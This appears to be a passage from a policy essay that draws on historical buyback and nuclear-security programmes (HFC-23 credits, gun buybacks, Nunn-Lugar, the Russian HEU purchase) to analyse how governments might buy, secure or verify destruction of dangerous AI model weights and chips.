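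The comparison at the two plants is convincing because the equipment was the same and only the payment changed, but it covers just two reporting periods. A United Nations panel checked the claims, and the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* concluded that they were correct for the specific plants but that other plants behaved differently. The panel also doubted that plants were making refrigerant only to get the waste, since the rules capped production and demand was high. It noticed that 14 of the 19 registered plants had their highest production in the last year of the period used to set the caps. Some may have raised output to get a higher cap, although growing demand could also explain the increase.

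Four Russian plants earned credits without such caps, under a separate scheme in which Russia approved its own projects. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that three of the plants had their safeguards removed and the fourth never had any. One plant's rate of generating sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from 2% to 16.9%. The caps in the United Nations scheme had discouraged plants from reducing their waste, but they seem to have prevented increases this large.

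The credits also helped reduce HFC-23 emissions while they lasted. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, estimated emissions from air measurements at five remote stations. Emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, then rose to 14,500 in 2014 as the credits ended. Some plants had apparently switched off equipment they already owned for destroying the gas.

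China and India later reported destroying nearly all their HFC-23, which should have reduced world emissions to 2,400 tonnes in 2017. Instead, emissions reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Either the plants had not destroyed as much as they reported, or undeclared plants were releasing the gas. Air measurements exposed the gap without relying on the sellers' reports, but no comparable measurement can reveal hidden copies of a model.

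### Gun buybacks with and without a ban

American cities that buy back guns typically pay $25 to $200 per gun, collect 1,000 or fewer, and let sellers buy replacements. Ferrazares and colleagues compared crime before and after buybacks, using police data from 1991 to 2015 for places with at least 50,000 people. In the version published in 2025, they found no reduction in gun crime and could rule out a fall of more than 1.2% in the year after a buyback.

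This result shows that typical buybacks are too small to make a large difference, but not that paying for guns can never work. A city of 500,000 people with the average American rate of gun ownership has about 600,000 guns, so a buyback of 1,000 removes less than 0.2% of them. Even if gun crime fell by the same proportion, the study could not detect it. *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States* (Charbonneau, 2023) makes a similar point.

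Australia's buyback was much larger and came with a ban. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, the federal and state governments agreed to prohibit self-loading rifles and pump-action shotguns. The ban covered imports, manufacture and sales as well as possession, according to *The main reforms*, a chapter on the new laws. The Australian National Audit Office describes a 12-month amnesty for owners to surrender their guns for payment, and compensation for dealers who lost business. The government collected more than 640,000 guns, about a fifth of those in private hands.

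Some owners did buy replacements. The Australian Institute of Criminology found that imports of rifles and shotguns rose significantly in the year to June 1997, and it cites anecdotal evidence that owners were spending their compensation on new guns. But the ban limited them to types that were still legal. Australia also had no gun manufacturers, which made new supply easier to control.

The effect on deaths is harder to establish. Ferrazares and colleagues describe one study that linked larger buybacks to a 45% to 78% fall in gun suicides, and another that found similar results for deaths that did not involve guns, so some other change may explain part of the fall. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, call the surrendered guns "low-risk", which would limit what any buyback could achieve. Still, Australia's ban is good evidence that a government can stop sellers from replacing the dangerous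 item, even if it cannot control what else they buy with the money.

New South Wales began another gun buyback on November 2, 2026, after the Bondi Beach shooting. According to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026), the buyback comes with a limit of four guns per owner. Owners who sell their extra guns therefore cannot legally replace them. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners handed in 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to surrender 8,946 more. But only two of Australia's eight states and territories have joined the national scheme. A buyback of AI chips would have a similar weakness if neighbouring countries had no limits on chips.

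### Holding out for a better price

In the 1980s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Afghan fighters hundreds of Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, and in the 1990s it tried to buy the unused ones back. The Afghans could not manufacture Stingers, so the payments could not create more of them, but they could encourage owners to wait for a higher price. Dawn's *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing* reports a price of $65,000 in the early 1990s, including the middleman's commission, and $120,000 after the September 11 attacks. An owner who had refused the first offer could get about 85% more.

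These prices come from an unnamed person involved in the deals, and part of the rise was inflation. The source said that 26 missiles had come back and more than 200 were still missing. A commentator told RFE/RL that probably not even the CIA knew how many still worked.

The Afghan government later offered to buy Stingers whether they worked or not (The Himalayan Times' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*). This avoids disputes over each missile's condition, but owners have the most reason to sell missiles that no longer work. A flat price for AI chips would likewise attract the oldest and least useful ones. Weights lose value faster than missiles, so their owners have less reason to delay selling, unless the government raises its offer whenever someone refuses.

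### The Munich plutonium

Undercover buyers can also draw dangerous material onto the market. On August 10, 1994, German police arrested a Colombian, Justiniano Torres Benitez, and two Spaniards at Munich airport after a flight from Moscow. Frontline's *Munich* reports that the men had brought 560 grams of mixed uranium and plutonium fuel containing 363 grams of plutonium. That is far too little for a bomb, but the fuel had travelled on a passenger plane.

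RFE/RL's *The Strange Case of the Plutonium Smuggled from Moscow* reports two versions of events. The German foreign intelligence service, the BND, said its agents in Madrid had heard about a planned delivery and warned the police. The magazine Der Spiegel claimed that the BND had spread word among Spanish criminals that buyers wanted weapons-grade plutonium delivered from Russia to Munich. If Der Spiegel was right, the agents may have broken German rules that forbade inciting trade in dangerous materials (Los Angeles Times, 1995). A parliamentary commission investigated, and the BND's chiefs firmly denied the charge (RFE/RL).

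A large offer can give someone a reason to steal material that would otherwise have stayed in storage. German police counted 182 cases of radioactive smuggling in 1994, found no evidence of real buyers, and said most of the material surfaced in deals arranged by police and journalists, as The Independent reported. Officials from other European governments thought the stings had created an artificial demand, according to Statewatch's *GERMANY*. A former BND head defended such operations by saying that poisoned bait is not the reason rats exist. Agents cannot buy plutonium unless somebody has already made it, and the operation did take this plutonium off the market.

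Moral hazard can also affect the agency making the purchase, because an agency that gets credit for each seizure has a reason to arrange more of them. FECL's *OPERATION HADES*, a critical account, points out that the Hades seizure came at a convenient time for the security services and the conservative parties, which won elections that autumn after campaigning on crime.

An undercover offer to buy model weights would be riskier than one for plutonium, because an employee could respond by making a new copy. Agents should therefore respond only to people who are already offering a model for sale.

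### Whether Nunn-Lugar money paid for new weapons

Critics of the Nunn-Lugar programme worried that if the United States paid to secure and dismantle old Soviet weapons, Russia could spend its own money on new ones. Dvorkin (2015) recounts that Republicans argued during George W. Bush's first term that Russia was investing heavily in modernising its arsenal and could pay for dismantling the old weapons itself. Funding fell in 2002 and recovered after a review known as the Baker-Cutler report. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003) also notes doubts in Congress about Russia's political and financial commitment to some projects.

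The strength of this objection depends on what Russia would have spent without the aid. If the United States pays $100 million for a project that Russia would have spent $20 million on, the aid frees at most $20 million for other uses. The other $80 million pays for work that would not have happened. In 1994 Russia left staff at its weapons laboratories unpaid for months, so it would probably have spent little on better security. The objection became stronger as Russia's finances recovered.

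Giving equipment instead of cash does not fully answer the critics, because a government that receives a free fence can spend its fence budget on something else. The U.S. Code also required a country receiving aid to be committed to investing substantially in dismantling its own weapons, forgoing military modernisation beyond "legitimate defense requirements" and not replacing the weapons it destroyed. But "legitimate" left much room for disagreement, and the president could waive the certification that a country met these conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012) reported that analysts were still debating those waivers.

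The critics were right that the aid could have freed some money for weapons, but in the early 1990s it was still worthwhile. A few more missiles would have added little to the thousands Russia already had, while one stolen batch of HEU could have given a terrorist group its first bomb. With AI, freed money can add to the danger more directly, because a laboratory that receives $10 million for security it was going to buy anyway can spend the same amount on training its next dangerous model. A government should therefore ask to see the existing security budget and pay only for additions to it.

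### Paying a thief to delete weights

A thief who is paid to delete stolen weights may keep them or demand more money. Victims who paid LockBit and other ransomware gangs to delete stolen data have had poor results. In 2024 UnitedHealth, an American health company, paid $22 million to a gang called BlackCat after an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare. The gang's leaders took the money and disappeared without paying the partner who had carried out the attack, and a second gang then demanded another payment for the same data. PowerSchool, which stores school records, paid hackers after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed them deleting the files. Five months later, criminals were using the data to threaten individual school districts.

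Nobody knows how often thieves keep their promises to delete stolen files, because victims cannot check that every copy is gone and a hidden copy may never come to light. Paying for a key to unlock encrypted files is a little safer, because the victim can test the key at once and a gang that sells bad keys will soon get a reputation for it.

Paying the full amount at once also gives the thief no added reason not to sell the weights later. Suppose a thief could sell stolen weights for $5 million and a government pays him $10 million to delete them. The next day he can still sell a copy for $5 million without losing the $10 million. Other thieves will also have learned that a government will pay.

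In 2023 about forty governments pledged not to pay ransoms. Such a pledge will be hard to keep if a stolen model could cause billions of dollars of damage, and a payment might occasionally give defenders a few days to repair their systems. But the payer should expect only a short delay, not deletion of the stolen model. A reward for information that leads police to the thief is usually a better use of the money.

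Lawful owners can also make threats. A founder who mentions a higher offer from another buyer is bargaining, but one who threatens to publish the weights unless the government pays more is behaving much like a thief. A government should get a court order against publication before it discusses a price.

### Rules that limit who can sell again

The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer or the climate, combines several safeguards. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) describes the Fund's rules for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, the family of gases that includes HFC-23.

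The fund pays only for factory capacity that existed by a cut-off date, which is January 1, 2020 for some countries and January 1, 2024 for others. Governments agreed on these dates in 2016, so manufacturers had more than three years to build capacity that would qualify. A buyer of AI chips should set a cut-off date earlier than the programme's announcement and use sales records to check which chips qualify. For weights, the buyer would have to rely on training logs, which a dishonest developer could alter.

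The fund also bases its payments on what a change costs. It will pay manufacturers of home refrigerators up to $13.76 for each kilogram of the gases they stop using, and most foam manufacturers up to $9. It can now also pay for reducing HFC-23, again based on the cost of the work. The carbon credits had paid according to the climate damage avoided, which was worth more than a hundred times the running cost.

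For AI, the price should be below the cost of producing another eligible item. The start-up in the earlier example might accept $25 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. But if training costs fall tenfold a year, somebody could build an equivalent model for $25 million after about seven months. By then the model might no longer be dangerous enough to qualify, but if the government kept the offer open and accepted newer models, developers could plan to train models just to sell them.

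A one-time offer avoids encouraging people to create more of the danger, if they believe it won't be repeated. The Multilateral Fund requires countries to promise an initial 10% cut without asking for more money, but also allows second and third payments to some companies, including those whose replacement chemicals later came under control. AI would create similar pressure for repeat payments, because a model that seems harmless today may become dangerous once someone finds a new use for it. The government could limit each developer and its main investors to one payment, and use its legal powers if they later produce another dangerous model. In a reverse auction, it could lower the maximum price in each round, as Germany did.

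Australia's example suggests combining a buyback with limits on new supply. The MIRI draft treaty would monitor chip production, which would make it harder for sellers to rebuild their clusters secretly. Such limits matter less for a small purchase. Ten thousand H100s are only about 0.02% of the world's likely stock at the end of 2026, so buying them would hardly affect prices or production, and the main concern would be what the seller does next.

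Payment in restricted goods, such as computing time in a guarded data centre, can help with that, but it cannot make up for a price that is far too high. The man in Utica collected $21,000 even though he was paid in gift cards.

### Holding back part of the payment

Money the government has not yet paid can still influence the seller. Suppose a developer hands over a model and promises to keep no copy, and the government will pay *D* later if no copy turns up. Secretly keeping a copy would gain the developer *G*, but the government has a chance *q* of finding out and cancelling the payment.

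An honest developer receives *D*. A dishonest one expects (1 − *q*)*D* + *G*. Cheating therefore does not pay if

*qD* > *G*

With $100 million still due and a 20% chance of detection, this deters any violation that would gain less than $20 million. The table gives the limit for other cases, including a payment of $39 million, the most the government should pay for the start-up's model.

| Chance of detection | $100m still due | $39m still due | $10m still due |
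|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5m | $2m | $0.5m |
| 20% | $20m | $7.8m | $2m |
| 50% | $50m | $19.5m | $5m |

The formula assumes that the developer cares only about the average financial result and can keep the gain even if caught. It also assumes that a cheating developer who is caught is caught before payment and loses everything still due, and that an honest developer always gets paid. A fine would strengthen the deterrent, because the developer would risk paying it as well as losing *D*. No payment of this kind will deter a developer who wants to keep the model for political reasons.

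False accusations weaken the deterrent. A copy might turn up because of a theft before the sale, or a distilled model might look like a copy. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of losing the money this way, the condition becomes (*q* − 0.05)*D* > *G*, and the $20 million limit falls to $15 million. The contract should therefore define the standard of proof and let an independent panel decide whether it has been met.

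The condition also has to hold for every person who could make a copy. If 20 employees share the $100 million equally, each has $5 million to lose, so a 20% chance of detection deters copying only if the copy would earn them less than $1 million. An employee with no share would lose only their job and perhaps their freedom. Everyone with access to the weights should therefore receive part of the delayed payment, and a reward for reporting a hidden copy would raise the chance of detection.

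Each instalment the government pays leaves the seller with less to lose by cheating. This matters little for chips, because inspectors can count them every month and would notice most cheating. If the chance of detection is 90%, about $11 million in unpaid instalments is enough to deter a seller who could gain $10 million by cheating. HFC-23 plants started releasing gas again when the credits ended, but a model loses its black-market value once anyone can download an equivalent. If a secret copy of a model is worth $20 million at first and its value falls steadily to zero over five months, the government could start with $100 million due and pay $20 million at the end of each month.

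That schedule is far too expensive for the start-up's model. The government has only $39 million to offer. Even if it held back the entire amount, it could deter a $20 million sale at the start only if its chance of detecting the sale were above 51%. Nobody has measured how often investigators find hidden copies of weights, and someone who runs a copy privately may never be caught. The Multilateral Fund requires countries to report on one instalment before they request the next, but the HFC-23 measurements show that reports alone are weak evidence.

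Sellers may also doubt that the government will pay. A bank or another neutral party could hold the money so that officials cannot cancel the payment over an unrelated dispute. Creditors and founders may still insist on some cash upfront, which makes the sale easier to agree on but does not discourage cheating afterwards.

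## Securing weights, chips and people where they are

Delayed payments can keep a seller honest, but they don't help when a holder refuses to sell. Russia sold the United States 500 tonnes of HEU from its warheads, but a 2013 study cited by GAO estimated that it still had at least 617 tonnes, plus at least 120 tonnes of plutonium. The United States could not buy this material, so it paid to have much of it better guarded.

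### Bricked-up windows and the two-person rule

Soviet nuclear sites had relied on watching their workers closely and punishing them severely, which became harder after the state collapsed. In 1993 the US Energy Department began helping Russian sites install better equipment and adopt new procedures. A 2007 GAO review describes two phases. Rapid upgrades could take 6 to 12 months and included bricking up windows, fitting stronger doors and locks, and putting seals on containers to reveal tampering. Sites also adopted a two-person rule, under which nobody handled nuclear material alone. Comprehensive upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised records of what each building held. Some sites also had portal monitors, which check people or vehicles for radiation.

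A fence mostly stops outsiders. The seals, records and two-person rule matter more against employees, who already have a pass.

By late 2006 the department had spent about $1.3 billion on sites in Russia and other countries. It reported having "secured" 175 buildings containing about 300 tonnes of weapons-usable material. GAO objected that the department counted buildings as secure after the rapid upgrades, even though work at 51 of them was unfinished. Equipment also helps only if people use it. GAO's *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material* (2001) includes a picture of a gate left open and unattended at a Russian nuclear site.

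Moving the material into fewer buildings would have left fewer places to guard, but consolidation went slowly. According to GAO's 2010 review, the Americans had hoped to help Russia clear 50 buildings and five entire sites by that year, but had helped clear only 25 buildings and one site. US officials knew of no Russian plan to shrink the nuclear complex, and the Russian government reportedly rejected a formal agreement on consolidation. Site directors probably had reasons to resist too, since a site that gives up its uranium may also lose staff and funding. Russia also kept the Americans out of three major weapons plants.

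### The cost of guarding compared with buying

Spending $1.3 billion on 300 tonnes is about $4,300 per kilogram, roughly a quarter of the $16,000 that the United States offered Kazakhstan. But guarding also has running costs, which US officials in 2010 roughly estimated at $150 million a year in Russia after 2012. Spread over the same 300 tonnes, that is $500 per kilogram each year, so guarding would become more expensive than buying after about 23 years.

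This comparison is crude, because the $1.3 billion covered several countries and the $150 million included warhead sites. It also makes guarding look too cheap relative to buying, because a buyer of HEU can sell it as reactor fuel. But Russia was not offering to sell the rest.

### After December 2014

The United States planned to hand over responsibility to Russia gradually and expected to keep helping until the start of 2018. In December 2014, after American sanctions over Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all the cooperation. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors. At another, Russia stopped a $1 million project to move the guards' building so guards could respond faster.

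Congress also restricted the work. Nikitin (2024), in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, notes that spending bills since fiscal year 2015 have barred the main non-proliferation budget from paying for certain work in Russia, though the energy secretary can waive the ban. No secretary had done so by early 2020.

Little is known about how well the sites have maintained their security since then. The last American assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, gave about 50% more high ratings for sites' ability to maintain their systems than GAO's 2010 review had found, and about half as many low ratings. Outside experts told GAO that the sites probably still had adequate protection against outsiders but not against their own staff. A few people feared that managers would cut security early in a downturn because it brings in no revenue. One expert thought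 that sites with their own income, for example from medical isotopes, could pay for it more easily. Russian officials declined to speak to the auditors.

When the cooperation ended, the United States lost its ability to monitor or influence the sites. This did not affect the uranium from Kazakhstan, because it had already been moved to Tennessee.

### Grants for weapons scientists

Guards and locks cannot stop a scientist from taking knowledge abroad. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

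The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to keep such people at home, as the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* recounts. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 2005 the ISTC paid $43.9 million directly to 24,984 scientists and team members, or about $1,760 each on average. This was a useful sum in Russia, where a mid-level researcher earned $100 a month in the 1990s, by an estimate the National Academies often heard at the time.

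The grants did not always pay for full-time work, so a scientist could take one and still spend part of the week on weapons. American newspapers suggested that the money was supporting military research, but the National Academies found no evidence of this. Russian critics worried that foreigners were using the programme to take their country's best ideas and scientists.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. Overall, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, including 12% of those with grants and 25% of those without.

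With about 300 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the grants may not have caused all of it, because scientists who win grants may have better prospects at home anyway. A fairer test would compare them with applicants who were turned down, but those made up only 12% of the sample, and the 25% figure combines them with people who never applied. The ISTC programme also paid for the survey. The atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about bombs.

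The survey is still decent evidence that modest grants help. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to leave than those with only Russian ones, so contact with foreign colleagues may have mattered as well as money. But one in eight grant recipients would have considered leaving.

Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, which later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* argues that Russian scientists no longer had the political influence to save the programme, while the security services had gained power.

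### RAND's five levels for model weights

AI developers have a common scale for judging how well they protect their weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published it in 2024 in a study for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways attackers might get at weights and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget |
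|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers in a standard operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | $1 billion |

Leading developers seem to be at about SL3 as of 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them there and warns that SL3 does not protect against attackers with greater resources. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk, guessed that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few might have begun on SL4. These are outsiders' estimates, and the speaker noted that companies do not publish their levels.

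Companies' own statements mostly describe their aims. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers the standard should stop, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but includes state-sponsored hackers only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's abilities, but AI Lab Watch complained that the recommendations lacked detail and that nobody could hold the company to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have made no public security commitments at all.

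Nobody appears to have reached SL5. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard for data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years.

Competition also discourages companies from going further alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of its former commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it could otherwise fall behind. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

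The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Auditors could check how well the companies protect their weights, if the audit standards cover weight security. But the accord does not bind the small developers with weak security who most need help.

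### Protecting weights and chips

Several of the Russian measures have close equivalents for weights:

- **Fewer copies.** A developer can delete old checkpoints and keep the rest in one or two well-guarded places, much as the Americans wanted Russia to use fewer buildings.
- **Limited access.** Most employees can work with a model without ever being able to download it. For the few who can, the two-person rule works as well for files as for uranium.
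- **Protected hardware.** Special hardware can store and run the weights without letting even the machine's operator read them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that this would give attackers far fewer ways in, but treats the strongest versions as something still to be developed.
- **Limits on outbound data.** These do the job of a portal monitor, because weights are far larger than anything a chatbot normally sends out.
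- **Staff vetting.** Background checks and good working conditions reduce the risk from insiders, though they cannot remove it.

Capping the data that can leave a developer's servers can greatly slow the theft of model weights. As a rough example, a chatbot that writes a billion words a day sends out about 6 gigabytes of text. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, a thief can use only the remaining 4 gigabytes and would need 250 days to copy out a one-terabyte model. Without a cap, the theft could take 13 minutes over a fast link. By the end of the 250 days, anyone could probably download an equally capable model. The cap does not stop somebody from walking out with a drive, so the building needs guards too.

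Chips are easier to protect. Locks, cameras, seals on the racks and regular counts of serial numbers would work much as they did in Russia. Ten guards paid $100,000 a year would cost $1 million annually, less than 1% of the value of the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. A government could easily afford that while a bankruptcy court settles the creditors' claims.

### Three offers to an insecure holder

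A government could offer an insecure developer money for upgrades, a safer place to keep its model, or jobs for its key staff.

| Offer | Who pays | Who inspects | If funding stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded upgrades | Government, with a growing share from the developer | A regulator or outside auditor | Equipment stays, but upkeep and inspections may end |
| Secure hosting | Developer pays normal rent, government pays for extra security | An auditor independent of the host | Developer may want the weights back |
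| Jobs for key staff | Government or a new employer | The employer can check their work, but not what they know | People leave and take their knowledge with them |

**Funded upgrades** require the least from the developer, which keeps its model and its business. Suppose upgrades cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 3%, similar models will become public in five months, and a theft before then would cause $1 billion of damage. If the upgrades take two months to install, they prevent about $18 million of expected damage in the remaining three. That far exceeds the price of a few million dollars of security equipment. But if they take six months, the fastest pace for rapid upgrades in Russia, they come too late for this model and can protect only the developer's next one.

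Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare ways to make developers meet security standards. They expect a law enforced by a new government institute, which could inspect sites, test defences and suspend a developer's operations, to provide the most security but also to burden companies the most. An industry certification scheme would be easier to join but probably less strict. A scheme that authorises developers to sell to the federal government would not cover companies that do not want government customers. A subsidy tied to inspections could give small developers some of the incentive they lack to meet the standards. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that the government make staff vetting and test attacks on developers' defences more widely available.

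**Secure hosting** means a trusted party, such as a cloud company or a national laboratory, stores the weights and runs the model. The developer still owns the model and uses it remotely. Many developers already rent computers from cloud companies, so secure hosting would add tighter security and a rule that nobody can download the weights. Hosting could start sooner than upgrades because the guarded data centre already exists. Hosting works only if the developer deletes its other copies.

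Putting many models in one place can reduce the risk, even though it creates a more tempting target. If ten developers hold equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 65%, but it is only 10% for a single host with the same chance of theft as each developer. If the models have different dangerous abilities, one break-in at the host could do more harm than a theft from one developer, so the host has to be much more secure than the developers were.

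A leading AI company has the skills to host the weights but could study a competitor's model, so a neutral operator or hardware that hides the weights from the host would be better. The contract should also say what happens when the subsidy ends. Otherwise the developer could ask for the weights back and put them on the old server. A sensible rule would let the developer move them only to another site that meets the same standard.

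**Jobs for key staff** are suitable when a developer is about to fail. RAND notes in a later study that insights into how to build models are harder to protect than weights, because they are spread among many people and places. Such jobs would cost much more per person than the Russian grants, since one AI engineer at $300,000 a year costs as much as about 170 average ISTC payments in 2005. But a start-up may have only a few people with dangerous knowledge, and supporting 20 of them for six months would cost $3 million. The employer should cancel their access to the old weights on the first day, because changing jobs does not delete files from their laptops.

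These offers can work together. A developer that is short of money but still operating could move its weights to a host right away and use a grant to secure its offices. If the developer later fails, the host keeps guarding the weights and another employer takes on the staff.

### Rewarding neglect and helping a competitor

Subsidising security creates the same moral hazard as a buyback. It is also unfair to companies that paid for their own protection, because the subsidy goes to their careless rivals instead.

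A government can reduce the problem by making the subsidy temporary and the standard compulsory. It might pay 80% of the cost in the first year, 40% in the second and nothing after that, and fine developers that still fall short. Companies that already meet the standard could get the same free testing and staff vetting as everyone else. Some unfairness would remain, but refusing all help to punish the owner would leave the weights unprotected, and a theft would harm other people too.

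Competitors may also complain that the government is strengthening a rival, since better security would protect the rival's model and could win it customers and investors. The Russian programme is a useful precedent because the United States helped a much more dangerous rival. By late 2006 it had spent about $920 million to help protect Russian nuclear warheads, which included improving security at 62 sites. Russia kept those warheads and could still have fired them at American cities, but the United States was more worried that terrorists would steal them.

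The same reasoning supports helping a rival AI company protect its model if the main danger is theft. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a theft by a hostile state could intensify the race to build stronger models. But if the company itself is likely to misuse the model, a government should not pay for better security, because it would not prevent the misuse.

Help for foreign laboratories would probably have to be more limited. They would have good reason to fear that American security advisers were spies, and the Americans would worry about teaching a rival how to hide its work. GAO found in 2010 that political sensitivities had limited American nuclear security work in China and India to training, demonstration projects and exchanges of good practice. Published AI security standards could be shared in the same way, without any foreign inspector going near the weights.

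## Destroying chips and checking that weights are gone

A government that buys dangerous chips or weights to destroy them needs evidence that it received the genuine items and that nothing survived. In the Russian uranium purchase, American inspectors had to collect such evidence at a former enemy's plants inside closed cities. They got strong evidence that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium, but weaker evidence of where the uranium had come from.

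### Three pipes at a blending plant

At the Russian blending plants, uranium in gas form flowed through three pipes that met in a T. One pipe carried HEU enriched to about 90%, another carried uranium enriched to about 1.5%, and the third carried away the mixture, reactor fuel enriched to about 4%. The two governments had agreed that monitoring should not require cutting into the pipes, so the American equipment had to measure the gas through the pipe walls.

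The blend-down monitoring system did this with neutrons, as Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues (2005), in *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor*, explain:

1. A radioactive source beside the pipe gives off neutrons, which split some of the U-235 nuclei in the passing gas.
2. A shutter that absorbs neutrons opens and closes, so the gas carries the fragments away in pulses.
3. Detectors further along the pipe pick up gamma rays from the fragments.
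4. The delay between the shutter opening and the signal gives the speed of the gas, and the strength of the signal gives the amount of U-235 in each metre of pipe.
5. A computer multiplies the two to get the flow.

*Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 1999) gives an example in which the detectors are 3 metres from the source and the gas moves at half a metre a second, so the signal arrives after 6 seconds. If each metre of pipe held 1 gram of U-235, about 43 kilograms would pass in a day.

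The system could also trace the HEU into the mixture. The shutter on the HEU pipe opened and closed for ten minutes, then stayed shut for ten. If the gamma rays in the product pipe rose and fell on the same 20-minute cycle, HEU had to be flowing into the product. Without this test, a plant could in theory have recirculated the same HEU past the detectors while making the fuel some other way. A separate instrument measured the enrichment in each pipe.

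The specification allowed the flow readings an error of 20% in either direction, according to GAO's *Status of Transparency Measures for U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (1999). The plant at Novouralsk was due to blend 12 tonnes of HEU in 1999, and 20% of that is enough for nearly a hundred crude bombs. But the Americans could also calculate the amount of HEU from the weight and enrichment of the fuel they received, so the equipment on the pipes mainly had to show that HEU really was going in. Mixing 90% uranium with 1.5% uranium to get 4.4% fuel takes 3.3% HEU, so a full year's 915 tonnes of fuel would contain 30 tonnes of it.

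### Visits, seals and documents

Inspectors also followed the uranium before it reached the pipes. *U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Benton, Thomas and colleagues, 1999) describes how they checked weapon parts that arrived in sealed containers. The inspectors recorded the containers' serial numbers and used a radiation detector to check that they held HEU. Before technicians moved a part to another container, the inspectors confirmed that the new one was empty. After the move, they measured both to check that the HEU was in the new container and none remained in the old one. They measured the uranium again after the plant had cut it into shavings and burned it to an oxide. They also put American seals on randomly selected containers and checked them before and after each transfer.

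The checks took a lot of work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) reports 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year with portable detectors. The Energy Department spent about $44 million on the checks in fiscal years 1994 to 1998, about 5% of what USEC had paid Russia by April 1999.

Inspectors could visit each plant six times a year for up to five days, but they had to give 30 working days' notice. At Novouralsk they had a permanent office from August 1996 and could enter the plant daily. Pavlov and Rybachenkov write that remote monitoring later made regular visits unnecessary. But Sandia National Laboratories' *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program* (2010) and the Livermore article both describe continuing visits. These two accounts are more likely to be right because both laboratories supplied inspectors.

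Russian officials checked the plants' records for secrets and sent them on within two months, according to *Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Mastal, Benton and Glaser, 1999). If Russia considered a record commercially sensitive, inspectors could only copy it by hand. Analysts in the United States then compared the documents with the inspectors' notes and gave any open questions to the next team.

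### What the inspectors could not confirm

The United States had no access to the plants where Russia took its warheads apart. The instruments could show that uranium was weapons-grade, but not that it came from a weapon. Livermore's article slightly overstates the case when it credits the programme with assuring both governments that the HEU came from dismantled weapons, because inspectors saw containers of weapon parts but never saw anyone take the parts out of a warhead. This gap hardly mattered for preventing theft, since HEU from a storeroom is as dangerous as HEU from a bomb, but it mattered more for disarmament, because Russia could have sold spare uranium and kept its warheads.

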